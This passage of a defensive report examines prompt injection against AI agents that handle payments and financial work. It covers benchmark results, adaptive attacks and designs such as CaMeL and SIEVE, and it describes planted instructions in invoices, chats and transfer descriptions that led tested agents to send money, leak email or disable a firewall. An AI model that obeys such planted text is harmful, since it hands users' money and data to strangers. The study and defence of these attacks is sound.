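An agent may make the first step harder to notice. Banks look for signs such as a login from an unfamiliar device, but an agent in the customer's browser uses the customer's device and session. The payment can also be one the customer expects. If an agent pays a plumber's invoice into the wrong account, the customer may learn of the theft only when the plumber complains. Business email compromise works the same way, and the delay gives the thief time to move the money.

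Some uses of planted text avoid the problem because the money comes from ordinary sales. The seller of military glasses wanted an AI reviewer to approve an advertisement so that people would buy the goods. A business that gets an agent to recommend it also earns its money from customers. This may partly explain why Khodayari and colleagues found 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputations and only 13 to steal data, although pranks and protests, which earn nothing, outnumber both.

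Attackers can also make money from stolen information. A login code like the one in the Comet demonstration opens another account, but a thief who wants cash from that account still needs a mule. Medical records, tax documents and customer lists can be useful to someone without any transfer of money, so the shortage of mules is less of a protection for a government portal, which holds more information than money.

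For banks, the same reasoning suggests putting the most effort into the last step. A waiting period before the first payment to a new payee, or a limit on payments that cannot be reversed, makes theft harder whether the thief fooled an agent, fooled the customer or stole a password. The bank can also stop the payment without first working out which of these happened.

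## How often agents obey planted instructions in tests

Most planted text on the public web is crude, and the models in Khodayari and colleagues' test could only write summaries. Researchers therefore set up test accounts and attack them to find out what a more determined attacker could do to an agent that sends payments. The attacks' success rates range from zero to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests.

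In 2024, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, an early test that is still in common use. It simulates a bank, a workplace chat service, a travel service and a set of office tools. In the bank, the agent can read transactions and files and send payments. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, but the attacker has put an instruction in that file to send a payment to a different account. Ordinary software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did what the user wanted, what the attacker wanted, or both.

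Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, put the number of tests at 949 and describe three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share it completes when the planted text is present.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of tests in which it does what the attacker wants.

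The first two measures matter as much as the third, because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. The second also captures harm that the third misses. If planted text makes the agent give up, the attacker gets no money, but the bill goes unpaid.

Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences, including CaMeL, which the next section covers. But they often run it with fixed, published attack texts, so a low attack success rate may only show that a model has learned to recognise those texts.

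### Real services and a small payment

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, used real services instead of a simulation. They installed OpenClaw, the agent platform that Varonis also tested, on a server and gave it a browser, test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Their 169 attacks had five goals, including making a transfer from the wallet, forwarding a summary of private email and switching off the server's firewall. A language model judged the results, and the team also checked sent mail, transaction records and settings to see whether the agent had actually taken the harmful action.

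Zhao and colleagues tried five models. Success depended heavily on where the agent found the text:

| Where the agent found the text | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Files on the server | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| A public web post | 50 | 0% | 20% |
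| All | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% |

Every model obeyed every instruction from strangers in group chats, including requests for the cryptocurrency transfer. Zhao and colleagues traced this at least partly to OpenClaw, which gave group members' messages the same label as the user's own words but labelled tool output separately. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, obeyed 18 of the 169 planted instructions, 15 of them in group chats. It obeyed three of the other 154, or about 2%.

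A bank could make the same mistake if its software passed transfer descriptions to an assistant as though the customer had typed them. Switching to a better model might not help. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack once per model, so small differences between the models mean little. Four repository attacks are also too few to estimate a rate.

### Harm the user may not notice

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines who is harmed when an attack works. Its test, StakeBench, uses a working copy of an online shop, where the attacker can write only what a reviewer or seller could, such as a product review. The team tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025. Planted instructions succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

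Attacks on sellers, such as getting the agent to cancel an order, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs. Attacks on users, such as getting it to make an unwanted purchase or leak an address, succeeded in about half. But attacks on users disrupted the user's task in only about 19% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for attacks on sellers. So a user who checked only whether the agent had finished the task would often miss the harm.

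Attacks also succeeded more often when the planted text asked for something close to what the user wanted. When it promoted a different product from the category the user was shopping for, the two agents bought that product in 71% and 79% of runs, compared with 31% and 28% when the product came from another category. Gong and colleagues' altered workshop time fits this pattern.

Sellers can influence an agent without making it do anything the user would object to. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5 assistant three options for each of various decisions, such as which product to buy. The assistant could read the user's notes or past preferences. In the attacked runs, the provider of one option added general instructions to its own material, telling the assistant to favour that option, explain how it suited the user and offer help with the next steps.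 The provider knew nothing about the user, and the facts about the three options stayed the same.

Other language models played the users and made the final choice. In three simulated environments, the share who chose the provider's option rose by 77.4 percentage points (from 9.5% to 86.9%), 47.0 points and 33.7 points. The personal explanation made the most difference. When GPT-5 also played the user in the first environment, it chose the option in 44% of cases if the instructions were only to favour that option, and in 80% if they also included relating it to the user.

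A lender could try the same thing in a loan description. The customer would see accurate facts and a recommendation that fitted their circumstances, and would then approve the loan themselves. Real customers may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, and in the test the provider's option always met the user's basic requirements. In a separate replay, the simulated users rejected every proposal whose details did not match their needs.

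### Injection and jailbreaking in financial work

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents doing the work of financial institutions, such as approving loans, reviewing insurance claims and screening for money laundering. The agents worked in 31 simulated workplaces with databases they could change, and an attack counted as successful if it triggered one of 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory cases.

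FinVault's headline figures combine prompt injection with jailbreaking and with a third group of attacks, which rely on false authority or emotional pressure. Averaging the results for the techniques in each group separates them:

| Model | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | False authority or emotional pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 38% | 35% |
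| GPT-5 Mini | 27% | 25% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 7% | 7% |

The model mattered far more here than the type of attack. However, all of these attacks, including those in the injection column, reach the agent as requests from the person using it. FinVault therefore tests how well an agent resists a dishonest applicant or employee, not how it would handle an instruction in a document that an honest user had uploaded.

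### A model's score depends on the product around it

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four safety tests and found almost no agreement in how the tests ranked them. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.10. The tests covered three different risks, one of them prompt injection, so this does not prove that two injection tests would disagree. It does show that a model's good score for refusing harmful requests, for example, is no evidence that it resists planted text.

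The success rate of prompt injection depends on the rest of the product as well as the model. In StakeBench, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the rate by 27 percentage points in one of two browser agents and by less than one point in the other. Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, also vary by task. All 200 attempted attacks failed in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen.

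An agent can also seem safe because it does its task badly. In StakeBench, one attack worked in 71% of runs when the agent had to start from the shop's home page, and in 97% when it started directly at the planted text. The researchers' review of the runs suggests that the agent had often failed at the shopping before it reached the text. A more capable agent would reach the text more often, so it could have a higher attack success rate even if it were no more likely to obey the text after reading it.

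### One attempt or many

Some tests allow one attempt per case and others allow hundreds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, it grows like this:

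| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Each transfer in the bunq attack cost two cents, so a hundred attempts would cost €2. The attacker might not need a second transfer, because the assistant could read the same description again whenever the customer asked about recent payments.

Real attempts are not independent, though. If they were, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 would have risen from 17.8% after one attempt to about 79% after eight. In Anthropic's test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. In FinVault, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 6.7% of the time on average, and each weakness faced eight techniques. If those techniques had been independent, at least one would have worked on 43% of the weaknesses, but the actual figure was 26%.

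The likely reason is that cases differ. Almost any attack works in some cases, while almost none works in others, so repeating an attack in the resistant cases achieves little. Earlier attempts can also affect later ones. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, and a bank that notices the first few can block the sender. The formula therefore helps show why a 1% rate is less reassuring than it sounds, but it is a poor forecast for any particular attacker.

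At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sends one text to many customers can expect 100 successes for every 10,000 agents that read it. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent. But if all the agents run on the same model, the results may cluster, with most texts fooling almost none of them and an occasional one fooling thousands.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Designers usually test a defence on existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and write an attack to get past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested twelve published defences this way. Some of the defences targeted jailbreaking and others prompt injection, and they included filters and specially trained models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero,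 but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Nasr and colleagues had more expertise and computing power than most thieves, and could make many attempts. A thief who plants text in a stranger's bank account also may not see how the assistant responds, which makes the text hard to improve. But the thief can often open an account at the same bank and practise there. Positive Security's testers found the flaw in their bank's assistant by using it as customers.

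The same problem affects later defences, including one in LivePI. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter that searches for suspicious wording with fixed rules that check each action before the agent takes it, then allow it, block it or send it to a person for approval. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this combination stopped every attack in the test and interrupted only nine of 899 actions on a separate set of ordinary tasks. But the team had written seven of the rules for resources in its own test, such as the wallet, and did not adapt the attacks to the defence. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the result as general protection.

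### What filters can do

A filter reads text before or after the agent does and tries to recognise an attack. It is easy to add to an existing product, because the bank does not need to change the model. The bank does have to tolerate the filter's mistakes. Yang and colleagues tried three general safety filters on FinVault's attacks and on legitimate requests:

| Filter | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
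| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 61% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 22% | 12% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks. Llama Guard 4 did best overall, but a bank that received 100,000 legitimate requests a day would get about 30,000 false alarms from it. Staff could not review that many, and customers would not accept that many refusals. Filters made for planted text in financial records might do better, but catching more attacks would still generally mean flagging more innocent text.

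According to Anthropic, its own safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer. The safeguards help, but they would not stop a persistent attacker.

### What training can do

Developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. StruQ separates the user's request from outside data in the model's input and trains the model to follow only the request. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that ignores the planted instruction. Both methods train on a fixed set of examples, which may not resemble new attacks.

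*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* describes a way to train a model using its own mistakes. The team starts with records of an agent completing tasks correctly and plants instructions in what the agent read. The model being trained then generates possible next actions, some of which follow the planted instructions. A stronger model writes an explanation of why the correct action is better and what the others would have caused, and the first model is trained on that explanation and the correct action. The team built 3,698 training examples from 402 ordinary tasks and 38 attacker goals.

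On AgentDojo, the new method cut the attack success rate from 7.6% to 1.3% for a small Llama model and from 17.0% to 1.1% for a small Qwen model. A second test, on InjecAgent, used an attacking model that learns which texts work. More than 60% of these attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. The new method kept the rate below 20%, which is a clear improvement but still far from the roughly 1% measured with fixed attacks on AgentDojo.

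Unlike a filter, training a model to resist planted instructions does not block legitimate text outright, but it can make the model treat so much harmless text as an attack that it fails ordinary tasks. A bank that does not train its own model also has to depend on the model's maker for this training.

### What has improved since 2025

The newest models resist planted instructions much better than the models in most of the studies above. Fewer than 1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview when it was operating a computer, compared with 17.8% for the earlier Opus 4.6, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results. Models from different companies still varied widely in a broader test covered by the same summary. After 100 attempts, attacks had succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos Preview and 75.6% of the time against the weakest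 Gemini model.

That broader test, ART, grew out of a public competition in which people submitted 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. Its organisers published the results in 2025 but keep most of the attacks private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact texts. Human competitors are also likely to try attacks that a company's own testers have not thought of.

Anthropic's models have continued to get better at resisting planted instructions. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, 5.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives rates of 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different rates even though they share the same underlying model, so small differences should be read with caution. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos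 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic gives the Mythos versions looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

Coding agents improved too. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts in each scenario. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in an earlier coding test, but Anthropic may have made the test harder since then, so these results don't show that Opus 4.8 was worse. It is safer to compare results within one company's report than across reports.

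OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find attacks, and success rates differed greatly by type of injection. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Attacks placed in material that the agent read through a tool succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The second rate, about 75 times the first, is the relevant one for instructions planted in a bank transfer or an uploaded document. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* has since described that model as much more robust to jailbreaks, but a model can get better at resisting jailbreaks by its user without improving as much against instructions planted by third parties.

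In the best recent result, none of the attacks in Anthropic's 129 scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent. This is strong evidence of progress, and it makes it easier to understand why Anthropic lets its Chrome extension act without approval for each step. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 trials about one time in 20. Real attackers also choose their methods after a product comes out, so no sample of existing attacks can fully represent the attacks it will face.

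## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts: CaMeL

The newest models resist almost every planted instruction in tests, but their makers cannot rule out that some other wording would work. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes CaMeL, a system designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model that reads a stranger's text. CaMeL limits the damage by splitting the agent so that the part that reads untrusted content cannot itself take consequential actions, a technique called privilege separation.

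### Two models instead of one

Two years earlier, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

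Suppose the user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under a name such as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display VAR2. The privileged model holds the tools but handles only the names, so an instruction planted in the email never reaches it. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

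Under Willison's design, bunq's main model would get only a name for the extract that its sub-agent now passes on as text.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it would be hard to build and unpleasant to use, and because one programming mistake could let hostile text reach the privileged model. Debenedetti and colleagues found another problem, which Willison (2025) explains with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's email address from some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker while taking only the steps the user had requested.

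### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL keeps the two models, and adds a record of where each value came from (its provenance) and a check before each action. A task goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. It has read nothing from outside at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
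3. When the program needs a value from free text, it calls the quarantined model, or reader, which returns the value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, and either allows the call or denies it.

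*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a policy that lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source. The tags that list permitted readers guard against leaks. If only the customer may read a bank statement, a policy can stop the agent from emailing it to anyone else.

CaMeL's tags are called capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities they give no permission. They tell the policy whose words are behind a value.

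The planner writes its program before any data is read, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that CaMeL needed full descriptions of these outputs to work reasonably well. For a bank that builds its own tools, writing the descriptions is a modest, one-time job.

### The plumber's invoice under CaMeL

In the example from the first section, a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's emailed invoice for £240. A CaMeL planner might write this program:

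```
email   = find_email(sender="plumber")
invoice = open_attachment(email)
amount  = ask_reader("amount due", invoice, format=Money)
account = ask_reader("account number", invoice, format=AccountNumber)
send_payment(to=account, amount=amount)
```

Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the invoice to make a second payment or forward a bank statement. The instruction may fool the model that reads the invoice, but that model has no tools and can return only a sum of money and an account number. The program makes one payment and forwards nothing, and text in the invoice cannot add steps to it. CaMeL therefore prevents the attacker from changing which actions the agent takes, however the instruction is worded, and nobody has to recognise the attack.

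If the attacker has instead replaced the account number, the reader returns the false number. Even a perfectly behaved reader would do so, because that is the number on the invoice. The program then runs as planned and reaches its last line with the attacker's account as the payee. Whether the money goes there depends on the bank's policy. The interpreter knows that the number came from an attachment the user did not write, and the bank could use that knowledge in several ways:

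| Policy for an account number taken from an invoice | Genuine invoice | Altered invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse it | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Accept it only if it matches the plumber's saved details | Paid if the plumber is a saved payee | Unpaid |
| Ask the user | Paid if the user approves | Paid if the user misses the wrong number |

Refusing is safe but makes the agent useless for paying invoices. Nikolaou and colleagues' rule, for example, lets the agent send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. The £240 also comes from the invoice, so this rule would block the payment even if the agent took the account number from the user's saved payees. A policy based on Wang, Ma and colleagues' principle would let the agent take the amount from the invoice, but not the account number. A bank could also cap the amount in case the attacker inflates it.

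Checking payments against saved payees works well for regular bills, provided an attacker cannot add an account to the list. The assistant at the unnamed business bank could add payees from an uploaded invoice, so an attacker could have a false account saved first and wait for the next bill. Adding a payee therefore needs a policy at least as strict as the one for paying.

A plumber the user has never paid will not be on the list, so the bank has to ask the user. It can at least tell the user that the account number came from an email attachment, whereas an ordinary agent keeps no reliable record of where its data came from. The next section covers how to ask so that people can answer well.

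*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) finds that in 97 of the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's simulated bank, the attacker needed an action that a program for the user's task would not contain, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary of transactions. Separation generally stops these attacks without a policy. In the other 47, the program could already contain everything the attacker needed, as it does when the user asks the agent to pay an invoice.

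### The cost in unfinished tasks

No attack in AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL with GPT-4o, and the agent completed 54% of ordinary tasks, according to published results cited in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own test, the same model with no defence completed 83%.

Several groups ran CaMeL again in 2026. Besides Garby and Nikolaou's teams, they include the makers of two rival defences, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). Two of the groups also switched off the policies while keeping the two models separate:

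| Rerun | Simulated setting | Ordinary tasks completed, policies on | Policies off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Bank | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, Claude Opus 4.8 | Workplace chat | 6 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | All four | 49 of 97 | Not tested |
| *SecureClaw* | All four | 29 of 97 | Not tested |

Most of the loss in completed tasks comes from the policies, and better models do little to reduce it because they still cannot take actions the policies forbid. In the workplace chat tests, four recent models completed between 13 and 17 tasks with the policies off, but only 4 to 6 with them on. In the simulated bank tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 6 of 16 tasks and blocked 8. Garby and colleagues measured the same completion rate, 37.5%, with two other models.

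In the blocked tasks, as with the invoice, the user often does want the agent to act on something a stranger wrote. *Language-Based Agent Control* suggests asking the user in such cases. In a real bank, many of the failures in the table would then become questions to the customer. That is better than an unpaid bill, but it uses up the customer's attention.

CaMeL also needs more computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as an undefended agent on a typical task. The averages were higher, at about 3.6 times as many input tokens and six times as many output tokens, because a few tasks used far more tokens than the rest.

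Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a filter that rewrites each tool's output before the agent reads it. On the same test, it matched CaMeL in reducing successful attacks to zero, and the agent completed more ordinary tasks (74%). But some attacks got through when they used an attacking model that adapted its texts to the filter. Rewording doesn't help an attacker in the same way against CaMeL, because the planner never reads the text. A bank has to decide whether that assurance is worth having an agent that completes fewer tasks.

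Garby and colleagues tried to recover some of those tasks with an agent called Randori. Its planner can declare in its program that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular action, which they call endorsement. The planner must do this before the agent reads any real data. Randori also tests its program on an artificial version of the bank, so that it can correct the program without reading anything a real attacker wrote. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

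In both failures, the user had told the agent to read and follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Endorsing a payee taken from a document lets the document's author choose the payee. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the share of tasks completed with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's protection depends on an honest request from the user, an interpreter that tracks values correctly, and policies that suit the task. If all three conditions hold, untrusted text cannot add an action to the program or supply a value to an action whose policy forbids it. Debenedetti and colleagues say that prompt injection is "not fully solved", in a passage Willison quotes. They point out that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many approval requests may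 stop reading them.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the agent's answers are true. If a bunq customer asked a CaMeL version of Finn about recent transactions, the reader would still have to read the stranger's transfer description. It could include the false request to authenticate in its summary, which the program would display as planned. The bank could remove outside links or mark the summary as based on other people's text, but neither would make the summary accurate. Willison raised this problem in 2023, warning that an attacker could make an assistant talk its user into copying out their own private data.

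A second gap concerns tasks whose steps depend on what a document says. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions would complete it whatever the data is. Paying the plumber is data-independent because the steps are the same for any amount. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" and "do what this letter from the tax office asks" are not. For the letter, a planner could prepare a branch for each likely request, such as uploading a document or booking an appointment. A false letter could then determine which branch the agent follows, but it could not add a new one.

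The planner can also undo the separation by writing a program that is too general. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs with the policies off, the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and the attacks succeeded.

Existing tests include few tasks of this kind. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks and tried eight defences on it. Many had looked effective on older benchmarks because they kept the agent from using what it read. That restriction does little harm when the user's request already contains everything the agent needs. Some of the defences that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that they were useless for complex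 tasks. None of the eight was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

The software can also fail. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter lost track of where a value came from or let private information influence an action it should not have. They wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, and proved that its tracking is correct for every program it can run. Randori's two failures still happened inside this system, because the proof covers the tracking but not whether an endorsement is wise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies other gaps. For example, CaMeL places too much trust in the user's first message, which might contain pasted text, and an observer can learn secrets through side channels, such as the time a task takes.

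CaMeL is also limited because each policy checks a single tool call. It cannot enforce a rule about the whole program, such as "whenever the agent changes a customer's address, it must later notify the old one." Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the program before it runs, and ask the planner to repair it if it breaks such a rule. Their system caught all seven unsafe programs in a test about computer security incidents, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They designed the test to include violations that CaMeL could not express, so it shows what the extra check adds but is weak evidence of how often the problem arises.

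### FIDES and the case for narrower agents

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, relaxes CaMeL's requirement to plan everything in advance. Its planner works one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store the text and show the planner only a name for it. If the next step depends on the contents, the planner can query a quarantined model for an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no.

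This works for the landlord who wants to know whether the rent has arrived. Planted text could change the answer from no to yes, but it could not pass an instruction to the planner through a yes-or-no answer. If the planner does read the raw text, FIDES labels the rest of the conversation untrusted, and its policies block consequential actions.

With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Using GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under policy enforcement, and the gain rose to 16% with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the FIDES policy, compared with 62.5% under the paper's own policy, which uses the provenance of data. Both policies kept successful attacks below 1%. The comparison may be unfair to FIDES because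 it left out the FIDES planner, which hides untrusted text so that the policy has less to block.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends restricting what agents can do and describes several designs for doing so.

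This is an application of least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the access its task needs. CaMeL makes the principle easier to follow because the planner's program names every tool before the agent reads any untrusted text. For the plumber's invoice, a bank could issue a token that allows one payment of up to £300 and expires within the hour. If the interpreter then made a mistake, a thief could take at most £300.

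Meta turned a similar idea into a rule of thumb, the Agents Rule of Two, which it published in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, says the rule draws on a security rule from Google's Chrome team and on his own "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without human supervision should do no more than two of these things in one session:

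- read untrusted content
- access private data or sensitive systems
- change something or communicate with the outside world

An agent that pays emailed invoices does all three, so the rule requires a person to supervise it. A budgeting assistant with read-only access does only two if it cannot send messages or open links. An agent that moves money between the customer's own accounts on a schedule also does only two if it reads no outside text.

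The rule is easy for a product team to apply, but it treats a £5 payment like a £5,000 one. An assistant that does only two of the three can also still mislead its user, as Finn did. CaMeL can be seen as a way to do all three without combining them in one model. The program still carries values from the reader to the payment tool, so CaMeL also needs policies.

### Agents that work through a screen

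CaMeL works best with tools like "send payment", whose effects are clear from their names. A browser agent mostly clicks and types. The same click might open a help page or confirm a transfer, depending on what is on the screen, so a policy cannot separate safe clicks from harmful ones using the click alone. Choosing what to click is also difficult for a planner without access to the page.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a program covering the situations the agent was likely to encounter. As the program runs, a separate model looks at the screen, finds buttons and answers questions such as "is this the login page?" Its answers determine which branch runs next. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL in AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

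Foerster and colleagues report that the system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection, the protected agent completed 62 in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first. For a bank, the first attempt matters more, since a customer cannot safely let an agent try a payment five times. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step.

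An attacker could not add actions to these programs, but could still influence which of the existing actions the agent took. False content on a page could mislead the model that looked at the screen and send the agent down a branch meant for another situation, for instance to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of double-checking that model's reports, but their own attacks got past both. They also left out CaMeL's policies, which are hard to write for clicks. Separation therefore currently protects a browser agent much less than it protects an assistant that uses a bank's own tools.

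### Judging each action instead

Other defences let the agent read whatever it needs but check each action before it takes effect. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example very close to the plumber's invoice. A user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains both the real account number and a demand for an extra "service fee" to the attacker's account. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document, so a rule based only on tools or sources cannot distinguish them.

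Before the agent starts, SIEVE draws up a chart of the actions it expects and where each value should come from. If the user said to send $50, the amount must be 50. If the value should come from a particular field in a tool's output, SIEVE compares the two. Actions that match the chart go ahead. The rest receive a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

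A language model judges whether the action is necessary for the user's task. SIEVE approves actions that score at least 0.8, blocks those at 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest.

SIEVE lets agents complete more tasks than CaMeL does. In AgentDojo, 0.34% of attacks succeeded with SIEVE, and the agent completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks. In AgentLure, a test in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, 5.94% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 97.5% of ordinary tasks.

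But an account number in a free-text invoice has no field that SIEVE can check, so the decision goes to the judging model. That model's input includes the task history, which contains the attacker's text. If the text causes the model to give the payment the maximum score for necessity, the total score is at least 0.7 regardless of the other components. SIEVE would then approve the payment or ask the user, but it could not block the payment.

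*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for financial work that adds up risk scores over several steps. Fixed rules score each proposed action based on factors such as its size, the permission it needs and what the user has said. A small language model normally reviews the action, but a stronger model takes over if the last five scores add up to more than 1. In one example, a false trade invoice produced five steps that each scored 0.22. No single step looked alarming, but the total reached 1.1 at the fifth, and the agent referred the case to a person.

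In FinVault, the set of simulated financial workplaces, FinHarness cut the attack success rate from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. Using the stronger model at every step reduced the attack success rate to 8.4%. Like FinVault's other results, these are weak evidence about text planted in an honest customer's invoice. An attack success rate of 15% would be far too high for a system that made payments without any other check.

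Checkers and separation could work together. When a CaMeL policy finds an unfamiliar account number, it has to block the payment or require the user's approval, and a checker could help decide which. The checker's mistakes would then affect only payments already in the planner's plan, and could not cause a password change or a leaked statement.

### What companies use so far

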